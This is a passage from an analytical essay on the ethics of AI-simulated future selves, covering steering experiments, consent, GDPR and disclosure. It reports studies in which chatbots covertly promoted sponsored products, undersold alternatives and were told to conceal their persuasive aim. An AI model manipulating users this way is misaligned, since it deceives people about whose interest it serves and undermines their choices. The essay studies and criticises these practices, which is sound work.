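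A proper measure of steering would also count people who moved away from the option they were shown, which the published tests don't do. Quite a few people may have moved this way. The fit statistics for a regression in the paper (the log-likelihood and pseudo-R²) imply that about 59 participants changed their preference, but the table accounts for at most 39 of them. Some of the other 20 probably switched between A and B after meeting all three avatars. But some people in the one-sided groups probably also moved in a direction the table doesn't count, because the regression suggests that these groups changed their minds almost as often as people who met both avatars. If so, talking to an avatar may have unsettled people's preferences more than it pushed them towards a particular option.

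### What else changed

Decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how torn and uncertain someone feels about a choice, didn't change significantly more in any avatar group than in the control group, who thought about the decision without an avatar. The same was true of agency and future self-continuity. On average, future self-continuity rose by 0.36 points both among people who met only A's avatar and in the control group. If the avatars did change people's choices, they seem to have done so without making the future self feel any closer than ordinary reflection would, which fits poorly with the stranger theory.

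Seeing both futures may have helped people evaluate trade-offs, as the UCLA Anderson Review suggests, but then they might also be expected to feel less torn than the control group, and they didn't. Time spent on the decision is a simpler explanation. Everyone who met an avatar spent at least seven minutes on it, while the control group clicked a button whenever they felt ready to move on. The paper describes the control group's task both as their "usual thought process" and as "guided mental imagination", so it is hard to know how much thinking they did.

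The researchers recorded only what people said they preferred, a few minutes after the conversation. People who had changed their minds had weaker intentions to act on their choice, so some may have changed back by the following week.

The researchers' regression links changing one's mind to a stronger sense of agency beforehand (p = 0.062) and a lower sense of agency afterwards (p = 0.014). But it has 34 predictors for about 59 changes of mind, which is far too many for either estimate to be reliable. The researchers and the UCLA Anderson Review both emphasise the first result, which, if it held, would suggest that the avatars help people who already feel in charge of their lives.

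### How the futures turn out

Participants rated the avatars' reasoning about their lives and achievements 5.85 out of 7 for value, compared with 5.33 for how realistic they looked. People don't always judge accurately what helped them, but if these ratings are roughly right, the content of the life story matters more than the avatars' appearance, and the operator controls that content.

The researchers gave every avatar a happy life. This favours options that usually don't work out but are wonderful when they do, even though it looks fair because each option gets the same treatment.

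Take the participant who was choosing between medical school and currency trading, and suppose that a life in medicine is worth 80 points to this person if it goes well and 50 if it doesn't, with an 80% chance of going well. Trading is worth 95 if it goes well and 40 if it doesn't, but the chance of success is only 10%. The expected values are:

Medicine: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74

Trading: 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 40 = 45.5

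Medicine is a much better bet. But someone who meets a happy doctor and a happy trader compares 80 with 95 and leaves out the chance of becoming either one. Adding one failed trader and one failed doctor wouldn't fix this, since it would make failure look equally likely in both careers. The system would have to show failures about as often as they happen, for instance nine disappointed traders for every happy one. Nobody can calculate these odds accurately for an individual, but rough figures for traders in general would be better than nothing.

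A company with something to sell could also show a happy future for the option it profits from and an unhappy one for the alternative. Ana's app could show her the house by the sea if she saves more, and a cold rented flat if she takes the master's degree. Both futures are possible and each option has its own avatar, so the presentation would count as balanced. The life-path experiment can't show how well this would work, because nobody in it met an unhappy avatar.

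The number of futures could matter as well. In *Possible You*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that, compared with people who browsed a government website, those who saw a single future career became slightly more committed to a career and those who saw several became slightly less committed, but neither difference was significant. If the pattern is real, a service could show several futures to encourage users to explore, or just one to get them to sign up that day.

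### An option the user never proposed

Eight of the 40 people who met an avatar from an invented path chose that path. The researchers describe this as a more than sevenfold increase over the control group, but only one person in that group chose another path. If two had, the increase would have been less than fourfold.

The comparison is also uneven in a more basic way, because nobody suggested a new path to the control group. According to Science News, they were only asked whether they would choose one they hadn't considered before. Someone torn between medicine and engineering might like the idea of becoming a professor of bioengineering just as much if they read it on a slip of paper as if an avatar suggested it. To find out what the avatar adds, researchers would have to give another group the same suggestions in plain text.

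Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, told Science News that the new option might tap people's deeper desires or manipulate them into a bad path. He pointed to marketing research in which companies get people to choose worse products because they are new. Pataranutaporn sees the same result as evidence that people can imagine futures "which they would not have thought of by themselves".

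They could both be right, since an option can be attractive because it is new and still be a good idea. In the doctor-or-engineer example, the invented option also combines the two originals, so the user no longer has to give one up. That could be a real solution or just postpone an unpleasant choice. Asking people again a month later would help to separate the option's novelty from its merits, because the appeal of novelty should have faded by then.

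Van Baal also wishes that the control group had talked to another person, since people normally do that when they face a hard decision. Without such a group, the experiment can't show whether a simulated future self does anything that a conversation with a sensible friend wouldn't. Adrian Camilleri, a behavioural scientist, replies that friends often think alike, and that a chatbot may offer more unusual advice. But Ngangoue and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to challenge the usual choices of high-income users and confirm those of low-income users. If a life-path system has the same tendency, the options it invents might be bolder for people who already have more choices.

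*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), an experiment that did include human advisers, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Because of the fees, one fund was certain to pay out less, but this was hard to see. Compared with no advice, a chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by 29.3 points. Human advisers on commission also moved people in both directions, but less than a bank's chatbot did, by 9.9 points for the better fund and 13.6 for the worse.

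These advisers were amateurs paid to promote one fund, so they are a poor substitute for the friend van Baal has in mind. The result is more relevant to Ana, because her app has its own fund to sell and a chatbot was better than a human at getting people to accept a bad fund.

### A career service with paying partners

Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe how a company might misuse their system. A career service that partners with certain employers or colleges could create vivid future selves mainly for the careers those partners offer. Its users would feel that they were making up their own minds. The researchers think this influence would be especially hard to notice or resist because it comes through the user's own face, voice and values.

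An experiment on book buying suggests that such a service could be very effective. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue, and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling most of the readers. When people used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about the rate expected by chance. When they talked to a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, only 26.8% chose one, so most of the effect came from what the persuasive chatbot wrote about the books. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

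The chatbots seldom made outright false claims. They succeeded most often in conversations where they undersold the other books, either by attaching caveats to them or by describing them briefly and flatly. They praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so the data can't show how much the praise helped. The link between underselling and success is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their tactics during the conversation and may have used more of them on people who were easier to persuade. People may also be more careful when choosing a career than when choosing a book that costs a few dollars.

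If underselling does work, a career service could steer people even with an avatar for every option. The partner's avatar could talk warmly and at length about its work while the others gave short, dull answers. In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than its descriptions of the other books. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend balanced presentation as the default, but a rule that only counted avatars would miss differences in how they talk.

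### Manipulation by leaving things out

Suppose a hospital group pays the career service for each new nurse, and its operators sincerely believe that nursing would suit most of their users. Everything the service's avatar tells users about pay, training and job security is true. The operators also know that a third of new nurses in the region leave within five years, but they don't tell users, because they think the figure would deter them for bad reasons.

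In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) calls this kind of persuasion "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim, and sincerely believes it is true and justified. The persuader also knows true information that the other person might take as important evidence against the claim, and deliberately omits it for fear that it would mislead them. Finally, the other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The nursing case meets all five conditions if users believe the service is impartial.

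Breakey's objection applies even when the persuader means well and uses only sound arguments. People want to decide using all the evidence they would consider relevant, and they haven't agreed to let someone else remove part of it. By leaving out a fact, the persuader decides how much it should count, which was the user's job, and this makes the choice less the user's own. It also leaves the user with a fragile belief. A student nurse who is already in her second year when she first hears about the dropout rate has had no chance to think about it, and may stop trusting the service altogether. The persuader could also be wrong about nursing, and a fee for each recruit makes errors that favor recruitment more likely.

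Breakey argues that leaving out a relevant statistic is worse than using a catchy tune or an attractive model, as advertisers often do. People can step back from a tune and think, but thinking harder doesn't help when they lack the relevant fact. Breakey also rejects the objection that users are responsible for doing their own research, because they don't know anything is missing, and lying is wrong even when the victim could have checked. That objection still has some force for large decisions, since a person who chose a career after one ten-minute conversation would have been careless too.

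The MIT avatars also left out failure, but they don't meet Breakey's first condition because the researchers weren't trying to persuade anyone to choose a particular path. A service that promoted nursing only for the money would fall outside the definition too, because it wouldn't sincerely believe its own claim, though Breakey doesn't mean that this would make it acceptable. His account also doesn't cover the avatar's invented memories. If users take a happy nurse's stories as evidence of what nursing is like, they are relying on events that never happened, and the service has a problem with deception as well as omission.

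Breakey allows persuaders to concentrate on their best points when time is short. That might justify leaving out the master's degree in a ten-minute avatar session, but not in an app that brings the older Ana back every month, since there will eventually be time to mention it. Putting the missing information in the small print doesn't justify the omission either, if the purpose is to keep people from noticing it.

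Whether Ana is being manipulated depends mostly on what she has reason to expect. Breakey thinks a salesperson who gives only one side isn't manipulating anyone in this sense, since customers know what salespeople do. He thinks the case is much less clear when the salesperson is also the customer's best friend, because the customer may reasonably expect a friend to be frank. Ana knows that a pension company wants her savings, and she would probably be sceptical of its sales staff. But the older woman has Ana's face, remembers her childhood and seems to want only what is good for her. The more the company makes the older woman seem like a friend, the harder it is to argue that Ana should have expected a sales pitch.

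## Consent as the test of legitimate influence

The company behind Ana's app could say that she agreed to everything it did to her. She uploaded the selfie, read the paragraph aloud and moved the slider herself. Under the consent test, her agreement would be a complete defence if it was valid.

### What a valid agreement involves

*Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) gives five conditions for valid consent to take part in medical research. The person must be capable of making the decision, the researcher must disclose certain information, and the person must understand what they are agreeing to, decide voluntarily and indicate their consent. People can decide voluntarily under some pressure, but on this account a decision stops being voluntary roughly when the person has no reasonable alternative to saying yes.

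A drug trial ends, but an app can go on influencing someone for years, so the consent test also has to cover time. Before the conversation starts, the company would need good answers to these questions:

- What does the user know about the simulation, including anything that might change their mind about it?
- Which influence exactly have they agreed to?
- Could they refuse without losing something they need?
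- How long does the agreement last?
- How can they end it, and what happens to the decisions they have already made?

Ana's case is strongest on the freedom to refuse, since she could have closed the conversation and gone on paying €100 a month. She presumably knew she was talking to software, though perhaps not that the life story was invented or that the slider was coming. At most, she agreed to a conversation. Nobody told her whether tapping once also meant agreeing to the older woman's return next month. She can delete the app whenever she likes, but €250 will keep leaving her account each month until she changes the contribution, and pension savings are usually locked until retirement. If she changes her mind after a year, she can't spend the extra €1,800 on a master's degree.

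### Tying yourself to the mast

The best argument for the consent test is that people often influence themselves on purpose. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore anything he said until they had passed. *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) describes a gentler method called self-nudging, in which people arrange their own surroundings so that they are more likely to do what they intend. For instance, someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, where it goes hard, and reconsider while it softens.

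Proponents of self-nudging argue that it avoids the usual objection to nudges, because no outsider is changing the person's surroundings in a way that bypasses their thinking. But the person has to understand how the nudge works, just as Ulysses could protect himself from the Sirens only because the goddess Circe had told him what their song would do to him.

Suppose Ana goes through her finances with her sister in January and decides to save €250 a month from June. She knows from experience that by June she will have found something else to spend it on. She reads about the effects of aged faces on saving, and asks the app to show her the simulation of her older self again on 1 June to remind her of her reasons. The face, the voice and the slider could be exactly the same as on the original evening. If the simulation moves her to keep a resolution she made calmly, it is helping her govern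 herself, and banning it would take away a tool she had chosen.

The company could charge for this. Reijula and Hertwig give the example of a private firm that delivers boxes of organic food. Many of its customers had noticed that they didn't shop the way they meant to, and most of those interviewed thought that ordering in advance helped. Reijula and Hertwig propose a short fact box to tell people what they are signing up for. It would cover the problem, the self-nudge, why it works, how to use it, and its known benefits and side effects. A fact box for aged photographs would have to include the result of the large Mexican trial, which gained about one extra contributor for every 430 people invited.

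Self-nudging only makes sense if the goal is the person's own. One of Reijula and Hertwig's examples is a woman who cares more about the quality of her life than its length, and hardly saves. She is doing what she wants, though an official might diagnose weak self-control. On the original evening, Ana had given no sign that she thought €100 was too little. Reijula and Hertwig also accept that people can have too much self-control, as misers do, though they think too little is the more serious problem.

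Ulysses is an awkward example for the consent test because he ordered his crew to ignore him if he tried to withdraw his consent. If Ana tells the app in January not to let her lower her contribution before December, and in August she begs it to let her, someone must decide which request counts. According to Reijula and Hertwig, many countries' laws don't let people make binding agreements with their future selves. A waiting period might be a reasonable compromise. Ana could arrange for any reduction to take effect after two weeks, which is long enough for most temptations to pass but short enough not to be disastrous if she loses her job.

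She might want the same delay for increases. On the original evening, her simulated older self captivated her and she acted within minutes, so the simulation was more a temptation than a restraint. A sensible self-nudge would be a rule that she never moves the slider on a day when she has talked to her older self.

### Agreeing to a conversation and agreeing to a sale

Ana's wish to see herself at 65 isn't consent to being persuaded to put more money into a particular fund. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), an experiment with AI avatars that talked to people about sustainable shopping, recommends that commercial versions get meaningful consent to personalised persuasion, offer an accessible way to decline, and disclose who is paying. It didn't test whether these safeguards work.

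Ana's app would have to ask something like "May your older self encourage you to put more into our fund, on which we earn 0.5% a year?" Quite a few users would probably say no, which means they didn't agree to the sales pitch when they agreed to the conversation.

Another problem is that users may have to consent before anyone knows what the simulation will contain. In the life-path experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues obtained consent before participants had described their decision or uploaded a photograph, so the life story did not yet exist. A company also cannot tell users in advance exactly what an improvising avatar will say.

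People agree to talk with a friend or a therapist without knowing what they will hear, but they have a fair idea of what kind of thing the other person will say and what that person wants from them. A company could offer something similar by setting limits beforehand, for example by promising that the avatar won't recommend products, won't imitate dead relatives and will end the conversation after ten minutes. The user would then agree to a conversation within those limits, and the company would have to ask again before going beyond them.

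Ana was free to leave at any moment, but staying does not seem enough to show that she agreed to each sentence. People stay in conversations because they are curious, moved or reluctant to be rude, and seeing their own aged face could easily produce all three reactions.

### Which kinds of manipulation invalidate consent

Mandava and Millum distinguish three kinds of manipulation. They think each of them disrespects a person's autonomy, but only one makes consent invalid.

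Deceptive manipulation misleads someone about facts that matter to their decision. In the paper's example, a man sells a bicycle by saying it is in perfect shape when he knows it is in poor condition. The buyer agreed to buy a bicycle in perfect shape, so her consent doesn't cover the one she got. If the app told Ana that the house by the sea was a forecast, her consent to the higher contribution would be invalid for the same reason.

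Motivational manipulation gets someone to act on a desire that, on reflection, they would not accept as a reason to act. For example, a Hare Krishna member hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in supporting the group, but she donates because she would feel bad about walking off with the flower. Her consent is still valid, because she knows where the money is going and could have left.

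In circumstantial manipulation, someone wrongfully creates a situation in which saying yes is the most reasonable choice. For example, Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and deliberately leaves his wallet at home, and John pays for both of them to avoid a fuss. Peter has treated John badly, but he hasn't robbed him.

On this account, Ana's decision could be valid even if the app played on her reluctance to disappoint the older woman, or promised her a look at her future just to get her in front of the slider. The company would still have wronged her unless the manipulation served an important enough goal that it couldn't have achieved by better means. Mandava and Millum think Australia's plain olive-green cigarette packets may meet this test, since education alone hadn't reduced smoking much. A pension company would find it harder to show that it had no better means if it hadn't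 first tried sending Ana a clear estimate of her pension.

So valid consent doesn't guarantee that an influence was legitimate. Defenders of the consent test could reply that Mandava and Millum's standard for valid consent is too weak. On a stricter philosophical account of doctors nudging patients, a nudge invalidates consent whenever the doctor couldn't justify it to the patient.

Its main example is Alan, a public figure who says everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research but has never done so. Carl, a researcher with a grudge against him, secretly arranges for them to appear on the same live television show and asks him in front of the audience to join a trial. Alan sees what Carl is doing and has enough experience to avoid the question, but he is tired and says yes. Mandava and Millum would presumably call this valid consent, since Alan understood the request and could have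 refused. On the stricter account it is invalid, because Carl set a trap and researchers have a duty not to sabotage a volunteer's decision.

The stricter account also allows some influences that look worse. Betty has early cervical cancer and refuses surgery, partly because she is prejudiced against her black doctor. The doctor sends in a white nurse from her religious community, knowing that she will believe almost anything he says. The nurse tells her only that she should take the medical evidence seriously. Betty doesn't know the doctor arranged this, and she could hardly have resisted the nurse's influence. But once she looks at the evidence, she makes up her own mind, so her consent seems valid.

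Betty's nurse drew her attention to the facts, left the decision to her and helped her pursue her own goals. Carl targeted Alan's decision directly, and Alan ended up serving Carl's goals. An older Ana who explained that €100 a month adds up to €42,000 over 35 years, before growth and fees, and then said goodbye would be rather like the nurse. The woman in the app is closer to Carl, because she credits her happy life to a choice that Ana hasn't made yet, and the slider appears as soon as she finishes speaking.

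It is less clear how much a pension company has to justify. Doctors owe their patients more than salespeople owe their customers, and the stricter account leaves open which principles should apply in business. But the company chose to speak to Ana as her future self, which invites the kind of trust that people give to someone on their side. Mandava and Millum discuss a similar case at a research centre in northern Ghana, where residents trust the centre because its projects have improved their health. They imagine a new researcher who recruits volunteers by emphasising his connection with the centre. This is fine if his study is the kind of work that earned the residents' trust, but it is manipulation if he only wants publications.

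The stricter account creates a problem for anyone who wants consent to be the test of legitimate influence. If Ana's consent is valid only when the company's influence on her was justified, her consent can't be what justifies that influence, so somebody has to judge it on other grounds first.

### When the simulation produces the consent

Suppose that at the end of the conversation, the app asks Ana whether she would like her older self to come back every month and raise her contribution by 5% a year. She is moved and says yes. The company now has a clear record that she agreed to years of further influence, but she might not have agreed if the conversation hadn't just influenced her.

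Asking a user how free she feels wouldn't settle whether the influence on her was legitimate, because people can feel more in control after a one-sided conversation than before it. In the life-path experiment, people who met only the avatar for their second option felt less uncertain afterwards (their average score fell from 3.43 to 2.93) and slightly more in control of their lives (5.53 to 5.74). The groups didn't differ significantly in how much their sense of control changed, so the avatar may not have caused the increase.

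But outside influences shape nearly everything people want, so showing that the conversation changed Ana's preferences isn't enough to show that it undermined her consent. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, an essay on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks which influences undermine consent. He imagines someone whose family punished them whenever they wanted anything for themselves, and who has become sincerely and extremely generous. This person offers a visitor an ornament. Pettigrew thinks it would still be somewhat wrong for the visitor to take it.

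Pettigrew contrasts the generous person with Holt, who never wanted children but has one because their partner and an unjust society make life hard for childless people. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenting, and games that once seemed dull become a way of growing close. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent is fully effective, even though unjust pressure led to the first. Holt's preferences changed through paying attention to the child, which left Holt free to reach a different conclusion, whereas the generous person had little room to want anything else.

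In another of his cases, someone agrees to risky surgery after a lifetime of films, lessons and conversations in which only productive lives have value. Nobody threatened the person, but they never had access to another way of thinking.

Holt spent time with a real child, who was presumably sometimes boring or difficult. Ana spent ten minutes with a single story that software had written to turn out well. In that respect she is more like the surgery patient than like Holt, even though the app got her to pay attention to her old age. The comparison with the patient is limited, because Pettigrew is writing about strong pressure from an unjust society, and Ana can still talk to her sister or read about pensions. Someone who met the same contented older self every month from the age of 18 would be a better match.

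Pettigrew also treats consent as more or less effective, whereas the consent test allows only a yes or a no. A company could make Ana's yes more reliable by asking again a week later in plain text, showing the figures but not the face. In the small study of letters from an AI future self, most of the extra closeness people felt had gone after a week. If Ana still wants to pay €250 then, her reasons probably don't depend on the mood of the conversation.

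### Children and people in distress

*Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) reports interviews with 16 mental-health experts and six prospective users about chatbots that imitate the user, including older versions of the user. Some experts thought adolescents could explore who they are with these chatbots. One warned that younger users without enough maturity or guidance might find the experience "uncanny or bizarre". The researchers recommend screening people for existing conditions and psychological readiness, and see the chatbots as a supplement to professional care for people with mild symptoms. These views are informed guesses, since no mature version of the technology was in wide use. For safety, the researchers sensibly excluded prospective users with current suicidal thoughts, so the interviews include nobody in the group that most needs protection.

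Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested only adults, and say they didn't examine whether their avatars cause distress, unrealistic expectations or confusion about identity.

A distressed adult is easier to exploit but can usually still make decisions, so requiring that people be capable of consenting won't protect them. Suppose Ana tells the older woman that she has lost her job and is terrified of ending up poor. If the avatar answers with a story about how saving more made her feel safe, the company is selling Ana something by using a fear she confided. On the stricter account of consent, exploiting someone's anxiety counts as illegitimate control even if they could have refused. Ana's earlier consent does little to justify this, because she gave it when she was calmer and for a different sort of conversation. The decent thing would be to leave out the slider that evening.

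A parent's permission doesn't make it easier for a child to say no. In the Brazilian sunscreen trial, medical students projected pupils' aged faces in front of the whole class, where a shy teenager could find it hard to refuse. Mandava and Millum describe a vaccine trial in the Gambia in which some mothers said they had enrolled their children because other mothers were joining. They think researchers who deliberately used this peer pressure would be manipulating the mothers, but could still obtain valid consent. Their argument is about people who can already decide for themselves, so it doesn't support using peer pressure on 14-year-olds.

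### What European law requires for a face and a voice

Ana's selfie and voice recording are personal data under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), so the company needs a legal basis for using them. One basis is consent "for one or more specific purposes", as quoted on the Carter Center's *General Data Protection Regulation* page. Another is needing the data to carry out a contract, so a company doesn't always need consent to process a photograph.

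If the company does rely on consent, the user must give it freely and unambiguously, knowing what it is for. Pre-ticked boxes don't count, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, according to ISW Legal's *Article 7 Conditions for consent*. The company must be able to prove that the user consented, and it can't bury the request among other terms. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that consent is invalid if inappropriate pressure or influence stopped the person from exercising their free will. Making consent a condition of a service can also suggest that it wasn't freely given. If Ana couldn't pay into her pension without uploading a selfie, the company would struggle to show that she had agreed freely.

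The GDPR generally bans processing some kinds of sensitive data, even if the company has a legal basis, unless an exception applies. One exception is the person's explicit consent, which requires an express statement, such as ticking a box beside a sentence that describes the use. Just uploading a file wouldn't be enough.

A photograph of a face isn't automatically sensitive in this sense. Thomas Helbing explains in *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* that it becomes biometric data only when specific technical processing allows a particular person to be identified or authenticated. Software that adds wrinkles to Ana's selfie doesn't check who she is, so the company probably doesn't need her explicit consent for that. Voice cloning is less clear-cut because the software extracts the features that make her voice recognisable, but uses them to imitate her, not to identify her. If the app compared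 her selfie with her passport photograph to confirm her identity, the company would need her explicit consent or another exception.

Ana's answers to the questionnaire may be more sensitive than her face. The law firm Bird & Bird lists health, religious beliefs and sexual orientation among the protected categories. Future You asks users about a low point in their lives and the people who matter most to them, so someone could easily mention a depression or a same-sex partner. Ana's answers also include facts about her sister, who hasn't agreed to anything.

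As adopted in 2016, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an online service that relies on a child's consent to process personal data to get a parent's authorisation if the child is under 16. Member states can set a lower age, down to 13.

All these rules concern the use of data, so a company could follow them without asking Ana whether it may try to persuade her. The rules would help her more if the company had told her it would use her face and voice only to plan her retirement and then used them to sell its fund, because her consent wouldn't cover the sale. Article 7, reproduced on GDPR.eu, also lets her withdraw consent at any time. The company would then have to stop any use of her face and voice that relied on her consent, but she would still be paying €250 a month.

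## Transparency as the test of legitimate influence

Most of the problems with Ana's consent came from things the company hadn't told her. The app passes the transparency test if she could see that it was influencing her, how it did so and whose aim it served. The company might claim that it passes because a line at the top of the screen reads "You are chatting with an AI".

### Four things the app could disclose

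That line gives Ana only one of four facts she might want to know.

| What the company discloses | A notice Ana might read |
|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI." |
| The life is invented | "We made up the house and the visits. We don't know how your life will go." |
| How the method works | "People may save more after meeting an older version of themselves, so we show the slider straight afterwards." |
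| Whose goal it serves | "We earn 0.5% a year on everything you save with us." |

The company could keep the AI label on screen throughout and still leave her thinking that the house is a forecast, that the slider's timing is a coincidence, and that nobody gains from where she sets it.

Researchers who study nudges have drawn up similar lists. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, proposes that a notice meant to prevent manipulation should reveal at least that a nudge is present and what behavior it is meant to encourage. Pelle Hansen's stricter definition, in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics*, requires that people be able to work out who designed the nudge, what the designer intended and by what means. Neither definition mentions invented content, presumably because nudges such as the arrangement of food in a cafeteria don't contain any. A simulated future self does, so a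 notice that would be adequate for a nudge could leave out the fact Ana most needs, which is that the story is invented.

### Announcing a method and revealing each use of it

A government that wants people with poor diets to eat better might splice pictures of happy people eating carrots into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) assumes for the sake of argument that this would work. Thaler and Sunstein think the images would be objectionable even if the government announced beforehand that it was going to use them, because they are "invisible and thus impossible to monitor".

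Bovens explains this by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. The announcement provides type interference transparency, meaning that people know what kind of method the government uses. Token interference transparency means that they can also recognise each use of it. Viewers can't do this with subliminal images, so a government allowed to promote carrots could slip in adverts for itself before the next election. A student in a cafeteria, by contrast, can see that the salad is at the front. An employee whose company asks them to put part of next year's pay rise into a pension can notice that the company asked before the rise took effect.

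Bovens thinks nudges work best when people don't notice them. He doesn't insist on a sign next to the salad explaining its placement, and thinks it may be enough if a watchful person could identify the intention and complain.

Ana's company could easily announce that it uses simulated future selves to encourage saving, but making each use detectable is harder. No matter how closely Ana pays attention, she can't see that the company tried ten life stories and kept the one that moved the slider furthest. Students in a cafeteria all look at the same shelf and can compare what they see, but no other user hears Ana's story. A journalist could open 50 accounts to look for a pattern, or a regulator could demand the instructions given to the language model, but Bovens wants ordinary people to be able to detect manipulation themselves.

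The book-buying experiment suggests that a chatbot's influence can be very hard to notice. When Salvi and colleagues instructed a chatbot to promote sponsored books subtly and hide that it was doing so, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance. Only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

Thaler and Sunstein also defend a publicity principle, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, which forbids a government from using any method that it couldn't or wouldn't defend openly to its citizens. Applied to the app, the principle would require the company to explain in public why the older woman credits her house to the slider. "Because that story brings in the most fees" would be an embarrassing answer, though a shameless company could reply that everyone tests their adverts. The principle is better at ruling methods out than at showing that a method is acceptable,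 since somebody could publicly defend subliminal health messages that viewers still couldn't see.

More disclosure isn't always better for autonomy. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas imagine Maya, whose brain implant predicts and prevents epileptic seizures. Its warnings make her so anxious that, after talking to her doctors, she switches it to a silent mode. Kiener and Douglas conclude that people should know in general what a device does, and that notices about each intervention are worth adding only when they help. They also allow some details to be disclosed later.

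Ana might likewise prefer one clear explanation to a warning under every sentence. But Maya understood what she was giving up, and her implant wasn't being used to sell her anything. If Ana's company waited to explain until she had moved the slider, the explanation would come too late to help her decide.

### Whether nudges survive disclosure

If nudges worked only when undisclosed, an honest company would have to choose between openness and results. *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) tested this with defaults, options that take effect unless people choose otherwise. According to the team's earlier working paper, researchers gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would give to a fund that buys and cancels carbon emission permits. Some students saw a button preset to €8. Some of that group also read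 that the preset amount might influence them, that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, or both.

The default increased contributions, and in the published results none of the three notices significantly changed its effect. This finding was less certain in the working paper for the notice that mentioned only the default's possible influence. With five groups of about 43 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

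A later meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones (g = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). This advantage may not be real, since two corrections for publication bias moved it just below zero, though a third raised it to 0.40. The difference was also not significant when the analysis was limited to studies with a control group that wasn't nudged.

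There is little evidence that disclosure usually makes a nudge ineffective. Michaelsen found one experiment with real money in which disclosure clearly weakened a default, reducing the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%.

These results are limited evidence about Ana's app. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects in the meta-analysis, and only two of the studies took place in the field. People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, and knowing why the default is there doesn't reduce that effort. Disclosure could have a quite different effect in an emotional conversation.

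Participants may also have learned little from the notices. Michaelsen points to several studies in which about half of participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In other studies, people worked out what was happening without being told. In one, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. If the "transparent" and "covert" groups know much the same things, that could explain why they behave alike.

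A notice can itself be persuasive. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues mention that some disclosures explicitly asked participants to help the researchers, which may explain some of the largest positive effects. Ana's company could also write a persuasive notice, such as "We show you your older self because we care about your future".

### AI labels and fuller disclosure

Research on AI-written arguments is closer to Ana's conversation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

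The messages increased support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly everyone who saw it believed it.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that seems to conflict with the finding by Gallegos and colleagues. People judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, which can differ from how persuasive they rate an argument.

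*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment that compared an AI label with a much fuller disclosure. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy using facts and evidence and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no label. Another saw a card and a banner saying that they were chatting with an AI. A third saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion, and was also shown the chatbot's instructions, including the one to keep its purpose secret.

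Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the full disclosure. People who read the full disclosure also looked harder for flaws in the arguments and found the chatbot more manipulative.

The AI label probably failed because 98–99% of people knew they were talking to a chatbot even without it. It is less clear which part of the full disclosure worked. The researchers presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so the other groups already had some idea whose goal it served. Perhaps people needed to see the instructions, or perhaps they reacted to learning that the chatbot was hiding something. If the second explanation is right, a company with nothing to hide might lose less influence through disclosure.

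Salvi and colleagues got a weaker result by disclosing a commercial interest. They warned one group of book buyers that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and marked those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot promoted them without a warning. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1. The warning and labels may have helped somewhat, but most of the chatbot's effect remained.

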